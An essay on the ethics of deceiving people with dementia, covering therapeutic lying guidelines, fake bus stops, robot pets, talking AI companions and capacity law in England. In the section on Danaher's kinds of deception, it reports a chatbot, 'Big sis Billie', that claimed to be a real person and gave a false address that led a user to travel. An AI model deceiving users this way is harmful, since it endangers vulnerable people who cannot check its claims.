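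According to *Grief, Trauma and Mistaken Identity*, people often defend deception on the grounds that the truth would cause avoidable harm, or that withholding it makes possible some good that the person could not otherwise have. This is close to the utilitarian view, which judges an act by its consequences. But the benefit does not justify the lie if asking Nora about John would have comforted her just as well.

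Care ethics starts from relationships and dependence instead of general rules. *Is deception defensible in dementia care?* (Huang, Liu and Cong, 2022) brings this perspective to the debate. A nurse who thinks this way would ask what Nora needs from her. If Nora is calling for John at dusk, she may need company more than information. The nurse might meet that need by lying, or by sitting down beside her.

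A relationship also includes the carer. One woman told the inquiry that going along with her mother's beliefs was the only way to calm her, but that it badly harmed her own mental health. "It denies everything that is true for you," she said. Her experience is an argument against always playing along, even when it works for the person with dementia.

The two sides often appeal to the same values. In a 2004 review of the literature on truth-telling in clinical practice, the nursing researcher Anthony Tuckett found that writers on both sides cited autonomy and the prevention of harm. Both sides also lack observational evidence. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (2024) reports that no earlier research had observed staff lying to people with dementia or recorded the effect, and that people often call lies therapeutic without evidence of how their value is judged. Claims about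 how the truth or a lie affects residents therefore rest mostly on cases that carers remember.

### Ranking the responses

Carers have several options between telling the whole truth and lying outright. The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser ranks them in *A Tangled Web* (2021). She accepts that benevolent deception can be justified, but argues that carers often have more respectful and less risky ways to help. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, her ranking runs from distraction and redirection, which acknowledge a person's false belief or allow small distortions that fit it, to deceptive claims and outright lies. Dresser would allow lies only as a last resort, to protect the person from physical or psychological harm.

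Some cases are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he began telling her he was going shopping, which reassured her that he would soon be back. The story spared her a painful parting, but it was false, and he had made it up himself.

The Mental Health Foundation's panel set out five responses. It advised carers to start as close to the whole truth as possible and to move down the list only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. The table shows how a carer might use each response when Nora asks for John.

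| Response | What the carer might do |
|---|---|
| Telling the whole truth | Look through photographs with Nora and tell her about John's funeral |
| Looking for another meaning | Ask how she and John met, and listen for what she misses |
| Distracting | Invite her to see the new tulips, knowing that she loves gardens |
| Going along | When Nora suggests that John is still at work, agree that this makes sense |
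| Lying | When Nora accuses another resident of hiding John, tell her that he is at work |

The panel put looking for another meaning before distraction, because distraction may calm Nora without dealing with whatever is troubling her.

For the panel, the difference between going along and lying is who introduces the false idea. A carer who goes along follows the person's lead, while a liar sets out to deceive. In practice, a carer who only follows cannot use a false story to get someone into the shower. But the difference is smaller than the panel suggests. The panel says a carer who goes along neither confirms nor denies the belief, yet the carer in its own example tells Nora that it makes sense for John to be at work. Nora also goes on believing that John is alive whether or not the carer confirms it.

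The panel was also doubtful about lifelike toys. It recognised growing evidence that dolls comfort some people with dementia. It advised carers to offer a doll without imposing it and to watch whether the person reaches for it. But it thought real animals and children would do more good, with less risk, than dolls or robot seals. It acknowledged that contact with them would be hard to arrange, and raised questions about the children's and animals' welfare. The report gives no trial evidence for the comparison, and a visiting dog cannot stay overnight with a frightened resident. MDS accepts robots such as PARO only as an addition to human attention.

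### The Newcastle rules

In Newcastle, Ian James and colleagues found that nearly all the care staff they surveyed told lies, so they wrote guidelines for lying ethically. According to FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*, a lie must be in the person's best interests, for example to ease distress. Each care home should agree on what counts as a lie. Staff should assess the person's mental capacity before lying, and they should communicate with the family. For difficult areas such as medication, the care plan should include an individual policy.

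The capacity assessment protects people who can still decide for themselves. Kirtley and Williamson give the example of someone who refuses to wash. If the person has capacity for that decision, they do not have to wash that day. If they lack capacity, staff should first offer alternatives, such as a bath instead of a shower, and establish that not washing would cause considerable harm, such as a pressure sore. A carer might say that a friend is coming to tea only after these steps, and after agreeing this with family and colleagues. This is almost the same lie that MDS criticises in Mr Müller's case. MDS objects to lies whose main purpose is to make the carer's work easier, whereas the panel's carer has a medical reason and has already tried the alternatives.

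Supporters of the Newcastle approach also want to train staff in lying. In *Therapeutic Lies in Dementia Care*, James and Caiazza (2018) ask whether psychologists should teach others to be "person-centred liars". Mills and Jackman report that James and Caiazza conclude staff should learn to tell lies that meet the needs of people with dementia.

Writing a lie into a care plan lets colleagues and relatives challenge it, but it could also turn something that helped once into a routine. Mills and Jackman recommend that staff use an agreed lie consistently, but also warn them not to assume that the person will forget it. Only 13 of the 45 lies that the clinicians described were in a care plan.

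Of the 29 psychiatrists who answered Culley and colleagues, 21 thought the guidelines could improve communication skills, but only 15 thought the guidelines provided an ethical guide to practice.

### The fake bus stop

Kolb asked language models about imitation bus stops, which German nursing homes introduced to keep residents from wandering off. The stops may have a bench, a standard German bus stop sign and a timetable. Heilpraxisnet's *Schein-Bushaltestelle in der Klinik soll Menschen mit Demenz helfen* describes one at a clinic in Osnabrück, named after a familiar local stop and decorated with a picture of the square from the 1970s and 80s. The stop's message to patients is that they don't need to run away, because the bus is coming.

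Practitioners told Lorey that fake bus stops make people calmer and less restless, but Lorey found no study of their benefits and risks. Among the alternatives, antipsychotic drugs can sedate people and increase their risk of infection and death, while disguised exits restrict their freedom and are supported by little evidence.

Suppose a resident called Greta puts on her coat at four every afternoon to collect her children from school. Her children are in their fifties, and she once got lost on a main road. Staff walk her to the bus stop, where she sits, chats and forgets about the school.

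On Kant's view, the home should not have built the fake bus stop. Lorey also describes Graf-Wäspe's analysis, which uses a less strict test. An act with good and bad effects is permissible only if it is not wrong in itself, nobody intends the bad effect, the good effect does not come from the bad one, and the good is enough to make up for the bad. The bus stop fails this test because the home intends to deceive people. But Greta may not be deceived. MDS points out that staff cannot always know whether someone at a fake bus stop is really waiting for a bus. She may like the bench, just as some residents enjoy a robot cat they know is a machine.

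Under Dresser's ranking, staff should first try redirecting Greta, perhaps by walking with her and asking about her children. A sign and a timetable are closer to a deceptive claim than to a distraction, so the home could defend them only as a last resort to protect her from a danger such as the main road.

The Newcastle rules could allow the bus stop for Greta if staff have assessed whether she can decide to go out alone, consulted her family and written the arrangement into her care plan. But the bus stop is there for everyone, so it may also deceive the man in the next room, and nobody has assessed his capacity or consulted his family.

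The Mental Health Foundation's panel would reject the fake bus stop as an "environmental lie", a space designed to deceive. The panel worried that such spaces add to people's confusion, may bring back unhappy memories and treat all residents alike. It preferred taking people to real bus stops and shops, though it accepted that frailty and staffing make this hard. It also heard of homes that told staff lying was wrong while installing fake environments. The panel would let a carer lie to Greta in an emergency, but a carer can see that a lie is upsetting her and stop, whereas the bus stop remains in place.

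MDS is more permissive. It would allow a make-believe setting if it reduces a particular person's distress or improves her wellbeing in a specific situation, and if no other suitable option is available. The main aim must not be to relieve staff, and staff must regularly review whether the setting still helps. MDS counts not feeling deceived as part of wellbeing. It also rules out any standard programme, because the same person may respond differently from one day to the next, and something that once calmed her may upset her.

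Under these conditions, staff could take Greta to the bus stop on an afternoon when a walk and a conversation had failed. They could not send her there every day at four, or leave her there until supper because the ward was busy. The home would also need to keep checking how she reacts. Most homes would find these conditions hard to meet with a permanent bus stop, where any resident can sit with or without a carer.

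Lorey's own position is close to that of MDS. Lorey thinks a bus stop is permissible if the home intends it to benefit residents, but not if the home wants to save time by leaving difficult residents there. But intentions are hard to check, because a manager may want both. Lorey also suggests making the stop less realistic and adding sofas, bookshelves or films of landscapes, so that everyone can use it and visitors do not mock or pity those who sit there. These changes would reduce the deception, but they might also reduce the benefit if the stop calms people because they believe a bus is coming. Researchers could test this by comparing a realistic stop with an ordinary bench.

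According to Lorey, the bus stop becomes a lie when someone tells Greta that the bus will arrive in a few minutes. Staff could sit with her there without saying a bus is coming, and answer honestly if she asks.

### Past and present wishes

All these rules refer to the person's interests, which may have changed. Suppose Greta hated dishonesty all her life and once told her family never to lie to her, even if she developed dementia. Now she has dementia and looks content at the bus stop.

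In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, and critical interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes her life good. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. Dworkin argued that if she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, doctors should respect it, because she had been able to judge her life as a whole when she signed it and no longer could. By the same reasoning, Greta's carers should respect her wish not to be lied to. If she had instead asked for comforting lies, Dworkin's argument would support those too.

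Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that many people have no settled plan for their lives, and that healthy people may misjudge what living with dementia will be like. Unlike someone who can still make decisions, Margo can no longer change her mind and revise the document. In Dresser's view, carers should give priority to Margo as she is now, since she will live with the results. For Greta, that would mean giving more weight to her contentment at the bus stop than to what she once told her family.

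Dresser's concern for the present person does not make lying easy to justify, as her ranking shows. The present Greta can be frightened when she realises that no bus is coming, and she still has an interest in being treated with respect. So someone could reject Dworkin's argument and still object to the bus stop.

Karin Jongsma and Mark Schweda defend attention to the past on different grounds in *Return to Childhood?* (2018). They reject comparing people with dementia to children. Adults decide for a child partly by considering the person she will become, whereas a woman with dementia has a long life behind her, with values and preferences that carers can look back to. Carers need not obey every past statement, but Greta's contentment alone does not settle the matter the way a toddler's contentment with a toy might.

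The dispute also affects how much weight surveys should have. Most of the Oregon panel said they would be uncomfortable if their main supporter let them believe an artificial companion was human. On Dworkin's view, a statement like this could bind that supporter years later if it expressed a deep conviction. Dresser would be more likely to treat it as a healthy person's guess.

The inquiry heard many examples of people whose opinions had changed substantially in later life. Kirtley and Williamson therefore suggest asking people early on both whether they want the truth and how flexible their carers should be. That would give later carers better guidance than a single rule, though few people can predict every situation.

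### Common ground

The dispute is hardest when someone once refused to be lied to but now seems happier with the lie. It is easier when someone agreed in advance to comforting lies but is now upset by one. Dresser, MDS and Lorey would all give carers reason to stop, and Dworkin's argument need not count against stopping, because the person agreed to lies that comfort them.

Supporters and opponents of lying also agree that carers should try honest responses first and should not lie to save themselves work. Even a strict opponent can let a carer ask Nora about John without telling her he has died, since not volunteering a fact is different from stating a falsehood. Both sides want carers to know the person well and notice how she reacts.

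The remaining disagreement is mostly about cases where a carer has listened, tried to find out what is wrong and offered a distraction, but the person is still terrified and a lie would probably calm her. Supporters would tell the lie, while strict opponents would stay with her and try to comfort her without it. In practice, carers often lie before anyone has tried the alternatives. The Mental Health Foundation's panel blamed this partly on lack of time, which leaves carers deciding in the heat of the moment.

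## The philosophical argument about machines that seem to care

A carer who lies to a resident does so knowingly and by choice, but a robot cat can give the resident the same false belief without anyone saying anything. Philosophers and roboticists have argued since the early 2000s about whether this is deception, whether it harms anyone, and who is to blame. They were mostly thinking of older people in general, so some of their arguments apply differently to people with dementia.

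### Comfort that rests on a mistake

Sparrow (2002) made an early case against robot pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs*. Sony was then selling a robot dog called AIBO as "a friend for life", and researchers were suggesting that such robots could keep lonely older people company.

Sparrow argues that real pets are valuable because they have experiences and needs, so an owner can share an afternoon with her dog and be kind to it. A robot has neither, though it may stir the same feelings in her. He thinks feelings of love get their value from the relationship behind them, and love for the wrong object adds nothing to a life. To feel loved by a robot, she must believe at some level that it loves her, and in his view this false belief breaches a weak duty to see the world as it is. He thinks an owner who makes this mistake is foolish, but a manufacturer who intends or foresees it does wrong.

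Sparrow's main illustration adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. In his version, a family could connect their grandparents to a virtual world of parties and skiing trips while the grandparents lay in a drab nursing home room. He expects most people to reject this, even if the grandparents knew about it and wanted to stay.

*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), written with an aged-care consultant, argues that most people want to be loved, and that believing they are loved does not satisfy that wish. A robot that makes a woman feel loved therefore leaves her no better off, and may harm her, even if she is happier. Giving it to her for that purpose also treats her as an object to manipulate, which violates Kant's principle that people should be treated as ends in themselves.

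The claim that the benefits depend on a delusion is too strong. The Swedish resident Harry liked his robot cat although he seemed to know it was a machine, and the kidney patient who fell in love with PARO's eyes certainly knew. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes an owner who felt so guilty about selling one of her robot dogs that she turned down a buyer's $850. "Intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings," she said. Sparrow would answer that such owners still hold the mistaken belief subconsciously. This is hard to test, because the only sign of that belief is the attachment it is supposed to explain.

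He does accept robots as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top. Sparrow and Sparrow compare the pleasure of a user who isn't deceived to that of having an interesting view from the window, and doubt that it would last. In the Australian trial, residents' pleasure in PARO did fade, and a motionless plush seal did about as well on most measures. But some residents in Cornwall kept their robot pets day and night for months. His exception for toys may cover much more of what happens in care homes than he expected.

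Comfort based on a mistake can still be worth something, depending on what the person needs. A robot cat cannot love a woman who wants to be loved, but it does help a woman who is terrified at dusk and calms down with it on her lap, since fear is bad whatever ends it. The argument is therefore much stronger against robots as a substitute for love than against robots as relief from distress.

The experience machine thought experiment also applies less well to dementia, because it relies on what people want when they understand the choice. Someone with severe dementia may no longer have any wish about whether her comforts are real, and Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether her earlier wishes should count. She also cannot have a duty to see the world accurately if her illness prevents it. If anyone has that duty on her behalf, it is the people who choose the robot and introduce it to her.

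### Does deception need a deceiver?

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper doubt that robots such as PARO deceive anyone. In a 2017 paper, they argued that deception requires someone to intentionally create the false belief that the robot is a real person or animal. PARO can comfort people without such deception. They think deception is wrong only if the deceiver is manipulating the person for the deceiver's own ends.

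Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that the focus should be on the person deceived, since deception can occur without intent. Birds avoid the harmless viceroy butterfly because it looks like the inedible monarch, though the viceroy does not intend to fool them. Toy makers design dolls for children, but some people with dementia believe a doll is a real baby and give up their bed so it can sleep. If a robot's looks and behaviour lead someone to believe that it cares about her, she has been misled, whatever its makers intended.

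Sharkey and Sharkey think such deception is wrong only when it harms people or society. They see two main risks, that people may bond with a machine that only seems to care, and that they may trust it with decisions it is not fit to make. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also judges deception by its effects on the person misled, and calls for more attention to the long-term consequences.

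Outside dementia care, Sorell and Draper's definition would cover few cases, because people rarely mistake a robot for a living thing for more than a moment. It covers many in care homes. Dora wanted to take her robot cat to the vet, and the Swedish staff who tossed a robot cat into residents' laps wanted it to seem alive. Under their definition, the care worker is to blame and the manufacturer is not, provided the company meant only to sell a comforting toy.

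Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harm they should have foreseen. This argument is more convincing here because researchers have reported for years that some people with dementia mistake robot animals for real ones. A company that sells them a lifelike cat should expect that mistake.

But if only harm makes deception wrong, as they claim, then a woman who is completely fooled and perfectly content has not been wronged. Many people would disagree, probably including most of the Oregon panel.

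Andreas Matthias takes a middle position. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, he thinks a machine that says "I love you" always deceives, because it has no such feeling, and that its makers may foresee the deception without intending it. But he allows some deception in health care, and one of his tests is whether it serves the patient's autonomy, or her ability to run her own life.

That is a different standard from comfort. In one study reviewed by Wang and colleagues, someone encouraged a person with dementia to get up in the morning by saying that the robot cat was waiting. If she wanted to be up and could not get started, the story helped her do what she wanted. If she wanted to stay in bed, it got her up for other people's convenience, much like the carer's claim to Mr Müller that his son was coming. A robot that keeps a restless man quiet in his chair may comfort him but fail to meet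 this standard, because he does less.

### The illusion as a performance

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares machines that seem to care to stage magic. On this view, the designer, machine and user create the illusion together, as a magician and an audience do, and people who enjoy a magic show have not been wronged.

In the Swedish films, care workers and residents mostly played along with the robots together, which fits this well. The comparison also explains why the same robot can delight a resident one day and annoy him the next, since the people performing with it have changed.

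But the audience at a magic show knows that it is watching a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that older people with cognitive impairment may not, and Dora, who asked why she was being tricked, clearly had not known. The audience can also leave, whereas a resident may have the robot in her bed. Because belief can change from hour to hour in dementia, a woman may join in knowingly and later forget that it was a game, so a fair performance can become a deception even if nobody does anything differently.

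### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher argues in *Robot Betrayal* that much of this dispute lumps together different kinds of falsehood. He says a robot deceives when it sends a signal that breaks the usual expectations about such signals and this serves a further purpose, whether the robot's or someone else's. He then sorts deceptions by what they are about.

In external state deception, a robot misleads someone about the world, as when a diagnostic robot frightens a patient into treatment she does not need. In superficial state deception, it seems to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a feeling or ability that it has, as when it looks away but keeps filming with a hidden camera.

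Danaher thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception. Nobody can look inside another mind, so a man's partner can judge his love only by what he does. Danaher argues that the same evidence should count for robots, so a robot that always behaved lovingly in every way would deserve to be treated as a real friend. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whom he quotes, disagrees: "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

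He considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls it betrayal. The table applies his categories to machines that people with cognitive impairment have used.

| | About the world | Feelings or abilities it lacks | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cat | Nothing, as it cannot speak | Seems hungry or affectionate | Nothing, in a simple model |
| Pet avatar | Depends on what the technicians type | Seems to be one loving pet | Technicians who watch and listen |
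| Big sis Billie | Gave a street address and door code | Said it was real and blushing | That it was a program |

On this account, a robot cat hardly deceives anyone, but Danaher adds that the signals must be consistent and complete. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, so a sensible person would check whether it followed her round the room. By the same reasoning, a cat that meows for food but never eats is not hungry. People with dementia may be unable to make this check, or may explain away what they find, as Viviane did when she decided that her motionless cat was calm. Danaher's defence of robots that seem to have feelings is therefore weakest for the people most likely to encounter them in a care home.

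His ranking seems right for the pet avatar. He suggests asking whose motives any robot's signals really serve, and names the question after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with a man whose letters someone else is writing. The widower who loved his avatar Pony was in a similar position, though a team of technicians working in shifts operated the pet. Its affection may have been the least false thing about it, since a technician could have grown fond of him. Concealing that people were watching was worse, because he might have behaved differently in front of strangers.

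The chatbot Billie does not fit the ranking well. Its claim to be real falls into two categories, because it both pretended to have a body and hid the fact that it was software. Its affection alone would not have taken Thongbue Wongbandue to New York. Billie also had to give him an address, which was a false statement about the world. Danaher calls this kind of deception practically important but not very interesting philosophically, since a robot's lie about the world is as wrong as a person's. It may be the most dangerous kind for someone who cannot check a claim and may act on it within hours.

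The comparison with human lies also implies that if a nurse may sometimes tell a frightened widow that her husband is at work, a chatbot may too. This leaves out the nurse's ability to see the widow's face, drop the story if it upsets her and tell the next shift, whereas a chatbot at home could repeat the story all night.

### Will robots replace people?

Sparrow and Sparrow have little objection to using robots so that the same staff can give better care. But they expect care homes to use them so that fewer staff can look after more people, because staff account for 75–80% of the running costs of high-care homes in Australia.

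They also think planners underestimate what would be lost. A cleaner may be one of the few people a resident talks to. When he asks where she would like her chair, she also gets to make a decision and have another person respect it. In a later paper on robots in aged care, Sparrow concedes that human carers often fail to show respect, but says people widely recognise this as a moral failing.

*The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care* calls this a slippery-slope argument and says that critics of robots have not shown that the slide is likely or considered what might stop it. Fieldwork so far supports this objection. In the Japanese care home Wright studied, the robots made more work for staff, and in the Danish one Felding studied, they were in closets and an attic. Neither study found robots taking over from carers, partly because the robots were not very good at the job. A companion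 that talks all day without help would be a far better substitute, so the danger of replacing carers may grow as the products improve.

Monitoring could also reduce human contact. One professional interviewed by Wangmo and colleagues worried that carers with cameras would decide from a distance whether a call for help was urgent, and perhaps come later. A companion that monitors a person could have the same effect even if that person never talks to it.

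The most common defence is that many people would otherwise have no company at all. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, quote Nancy Jecker, who argued during the pandemic that robots do not deprive older people of company they do not have. An older person in the Swiss interviews similarly said that residents cannot have a nurse to talk to all day.

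Sparrow and Sparrow call the choice between a robot and nobody a false one. They would ask older people to compare a robot with all plausible alternatives, including shorter visits from a person and more public money for care. They would also hold a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people hears from roboticists and critics before voting.

Both sides can be right because they are thinking of different decisions. If a daughter cannot hire a night nurse and her mother is awake and frightened at three in the morning, her choice may be a robot or nobody. A government has more options, and its funding helps determine what the daughter can choose from. The defence is much stronger for her than for a ministry or a large care company, which could pay for a weekly phone call before paying for a robot.

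Some of the disagreement is about what care is. Leineweber and colleagues describe the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's distinction between care as an outcome, such as getting a drink to someone, and care as the contact between the people involved. A robot can provide the outcome, but most writers think it cannot provide the contact. Danaher's view of robot friends suggests that it one day might.

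### Childish toys and irresistible eyes

Toy-like robots may humiliate the adults who use them. Eva called the Swedish robot cat "too childish", and the kidney patient stopped using PARO out of embarrassment. Sparrow and Sparrow see enthusiasm for care robots as part of a wider habit of treating older people as problems to solve rather than consulting them as citizens.

The usual reply is that adults are allowed to like soft toys. If a resident enjoys her robot seal, taking it away because it embarrasses her visitors puts their feelings above hers. This is persuasive when she has chosen the robot or keeps reaching for it, but less so when staff put it on her lap without asking or speak to her in a nursery voice while she holds it. In those cases the staff are infantilising her, and they could do that without a robot. Design matters too, since a resident who would be ashamed of a baby seal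 might happily accept something that looks like an ordinary radio.

Another objection is that cute features, such as large eyes and needy behaviour, manipulate people. Sparrow noted in 2002 that manufacturers were already programming robot pets to sulk when their owners ignored them. Sharkey and Sharkey add that people find it particularly hard to resist a robot that seems to need care, and cite evidence that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in objects.

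According to Danaher's summary, Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel defend such cues by arguing that they trigger feelings directly, without any false belief, and so need not deceive anyone. This may well be true, but manipulation does not require a false belief either. People recognise advertisements and buy the products anyway. Similarly, telling a resident that her seal is a robot would not necessarily reduce its influence on her.

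The purpose of the cuteness matters more. PARO's eyes encourage a withdrawn resident to stroke it, which is what the robot is for. If a subscription companion sounded hurt whenever its user said goodnight, the same appeal would serve the company's interests. Sharkey and Sharkey cite the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who warned that firms could use people's bonds with robots to sell them things.

### Attachment and loss

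Sharkey and Sharkey fear that people with dementia who become attached to a robot will neglect other people or become anxious about the robot. The anxiety can be severe, as it was for the woman in Wright's study who refused to eat or sleep without PARO. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that regular reminders from the robot that it is a machine would prevent these problems, and think the reminders might spoil the comfort it gives.

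Sparrow regards grief for a robot as sentimentality, except when the robot has come to stand for people or times that its owner misses, as an old watch might. Whether the grief is sentimental seems the wrong thing to judge in dementia care, because a resident who screams for a missing robot dog is suffering either way.

Robots also break. Some in Cornwall broke within months, and staff in Sweden secretly replaced one resident's robot dog three times. One reply is that real pets die and favourite carers change jobs, yet few people think older people should avoid them. A robot cat also has the advantage that it can be replaced with an identical one.

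The reply is weaker for talking companions. A company can switch off a service for every user on the same day, for reasons unrelated to them. A new copy that remembers nothing of two years of conversation is not the same companion. A user with dementia may also forget why the companion stopped talking and think that her friend has abandoned her or that she has done something wrong. No reported case shows this, but a family that gives her one is taking the risk on her behalf.

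### What the literature covers and what it neglects

Leineweber and colleagues collected 248 publications on the ethics of social robots for older people through a search in early 2023. They sorted the points these publications raised into 60 broad categories. More of the categories concern people receiving care than any other group, with eight kinds of opportunity and eleven kinds of hazard. Privacy, deception and the loss of human contact are all prominent.

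Writers less often discuss effects on the rest of society. One concern is that people who leave care to machines will have fewer chances to learn compassion. Writers also rarely discuss the loss of a robot. The review includes a category for helpful robots that people stop using, but its main text treats this as wasted money or a maintenance problem for the care home. It does not discuss the grief of someone attached to the robot.

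These are impressions. The reviewers cannot say how many writers raised each concern, because after the first 100 publications they recorded only points that were new or especially well put. They also did not assess the quality of the arguments, and they describe much of the debate as speculative hope and fear.

The review covers only robots with physical bodies, which leaves out most of the newer products, including the pet on a tablet and Big sis Billie. Its one category for deception of care recipients concerns relationships that do not exist, which is roughly what Danaher calls superficial deception. Secret watching would fall under privacy or loss of trust. None of the 60 categories covers a machine that tells its user something false about the world, such as where the machine lives.

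## Consent and oversight

Families and care homes have to decide whether to give a particular person a machine that seems to care, while philosophers argue about whether such machines deceive anyone. Suppose that Joan, who is 83 and has moderate dementia, lives alone in Leeds. Home carers visit every morning and evening, and she is often frightened at night. Her daughter Alison first offers her a robot cat, and then a talking companion. The companion is a bedside speaker that runs on a language model, remembers what Joan tells it and sends recordings to the company that operates it.

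### Whether Joan can decide

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for mental capacity in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no or not deciding. An unwise choice does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.

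| Ability | Robot cat | Talking companion that records |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | It purrs and moves, and she can put it down | A program answers her, a company keeps what she says, and other people may read it |
| Retain | Remember this for a minute or two | Remember this through a longer explanation |
| Use or weigh | Decide whether she would like it on her lap | Compare company at night with the loss of privacy |
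| Communicate | Reach for it, push it away or say so | Make a clear choice about the talking and about the recording |

On a good morning, Joan might be able to decide about the cat but be unable to decide about the companion ten minutes later, because the second decision involves much more information.

It is less obvious whether Joan has to understand that the cat is a machine. Alison should tell her, but it would be odd if Joan could not agree to stroke it without understanding this. If she gets it wrong, the most likely harm is that she worries about feeding it. But what she thinks the companion is affects what she tells it. If she thinks she is talking to her sister, she may mention where she keeps her bank card. The test for the companion therefore has to include whether she understands that a program is answering and a company is listening.

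Tamir (2025) explains in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* that the usual rule, under which riskier choices require more capacity, is hard to apply to humanlike care robots. Companionship seems low-risk, which suggests an easy test, but a person may need more ability than usual to recognize that the robot is a machine. Tamir points out that a stricter test could be self-defeating, since people who recognize this may trust the robot less, and that trust makes them cooperate. This is a problem for a robot whose benefit depends on passing for a person, but much less so for the robotic cat, which some residents enjoy while knowing that it is a machine.

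### Helping her to decide

Under the Act, nobody may treat Joan as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her. Alison could raise the subject in the morning, when Joan is at her best, and keep the explanation short. She could also have the companion record a sentence of Joan's, then play it back on a phone. Joan may understand "Alison can hear this" much better than a paragraph about data storage. Alison could then ask Joan to explain in her own words what the speaker does, and ask again on another day.

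This is supported decision-making, in which a person gets help to make her own decision instead of having someone else make it. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to provide such support, and in 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that support should replace substitute decisions altogether. Under English law, someone else still decides if help fails. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in operation since 2023, provides options between support and substitute decisions. A person can appoint an assistant to gather and explain information, or a co-decision-maker who makes specified decisions jointly with her. A court can appoint a representative if neither is enough. In Dublin, Joan and Alison could therefore agree that neither of them may sign up for a recording device alone.

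Help with the decision can easily turn into persuasion when it comes from Alison, who wants to sleep at night, or from a company representative, who wants to sell a subscription. Tamir's list of what a person or her surrogate should be told is a useful check. It covers what the robot can and cannot do, what data it collects, whether it assists or replaces a human carer, and what the alternatives are. A sales demonstration is likely to leave out the last two.

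### Deciding for her

If Joan cannot decide even with help, being her daughter does not give Alison authority to decide for her. If Joan signed a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare while she still had capacity, the attorney she named decides. Otherwise, the Act protects Joan's carers from liability if they reasonably believe that she lacks capacity for the decision and that they are acting in her best interests. This protection clearly covers a home carer who puts a robot cat on her lap. It is doubtful whether it covers signing a contract that lets a company record her, because it applies to acts of care or treatment.

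Whoever decides for Joan must work out what is in her best interests. The Act lists what they must consider, including her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and values, and whether she might regain capacity and decide for herself later. They must involve her as far as possible and, where practicable, consult the people who care for her. They may not rely merely on her age, appearance or condition, so her dementia is not by itself a lawful reason to assume she won't mind. In English law her earlier views carry weight but do not decide the matter. Tamir would bind surrogates more closely to what the person once said and valued.

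The decision-maker must also consider whether something less restrictive of Joan's rights and freedom would achieve the same purpose as effectively. People often shorten this to "the least restrictive option", but the Act does not require Alison to choose an option that works less well. If the purpose is to calm Joan at night, Alison might start with a night light or a later evening visit, then try the cat, then a companion that stores nothing, and only then one that records. If the cat works, recording is hard to justify. If Joan mostly misses conversation, the cat does not serve the purpose, and Alison should compare the companion with a regular phone call from a volunteer.

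Alison's own relief matters to Joan indirectly, because an exhausted daughter may stop coping, but the Act requires the decision to be based on Joan's interests. People with no family or friends are in a worse position. The Act gives them an independent advocate for serious medical treatment and for some moves into hospital or a care home, but does not require one for a decision about a companion. In a care home, the staff who would save time by using the companion may be the only people consulted.

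### Wishes recorded early in dementia

People in the early stages of dementia can still write down what they want, but English law makes only some of these documents binding. An advance decision to refuse treatment binds doctors if it is valid and applies to the situation. People cannot use one to refuse an AI companion, because a companion is not medical treatment. But carers must still consider a written statement such as "never let me think a machine is a person" when they assess the person's best interests.

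A lasting power of attorney gives Joan a stronger tool because it can include instructions that her attorney must follow, as well as preferences that the attorney need only consider. She could forbid her attorney to agree to any device that records her bedroom. If Joan had appointed someone else and Alison bought the speaker herself, the instruction would not bind Alison, but the attorney could object.

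Whichever document she uses, Joan should be specific. If she asks only for honesty, her carers won't know whether she would object to a purring toy. She could say whether she would accept a robot animal, a program that talks, or an imitation of Alison's voice. She could also name who may read her conversations, and say what her carers should do if she later seems happy with something she has refused. Her carers would then know whether she wanted her past or present wishes to take priority, though which should is still disputed.

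Written wishes also become outdated. Someone who recorded hers in 2020 would probably not have thought of an AI companion that remembers her grandson's exams. The best time to ask a person with mild impairment about her wishes may be when she starts to use such a product, because she then knows what she is being asked about. A company could ask every new user whom to contact if her memory fails, whether the companion should continue, and who may then see her conversations.

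Agreeing in advance to recording is a weaker safeguard than refusing it. EU and UK data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but a person with dementia who has forgotten that a smart speaker is recording them has no practical way to withdraw. Companies can sometimes use personal data on other legal grounds, but those do not restore the person's control.

### Checking again at every encounter

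The nursing researcher Jan Dewing described process consent in a 2007 paper on research with people who have dementia. A researcher first learns from people who know the participant how she shows contentment and discomfort. The researcher then seeks her agreement in whatever form she can give it, and keeps watching for signs that she has changed her mind. Turning away, falling silent or pushing something aside counts as refusal, even if she cannot explain it. The researcher also tells staff about anything that upset her.

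The method suits the robot cat well. Joan's home carer knows that she hums when she is happy and plucks at her sleeve when she is not. The carer can bring in the cat, say that it is a robot, and hold it where Joan can see it. If Joan reaches out, the carer puts it on her lap. If she turns her head, the carer takes it away and perhaps tries again another day. Joan can also stop by putting the cat on the floor herself.

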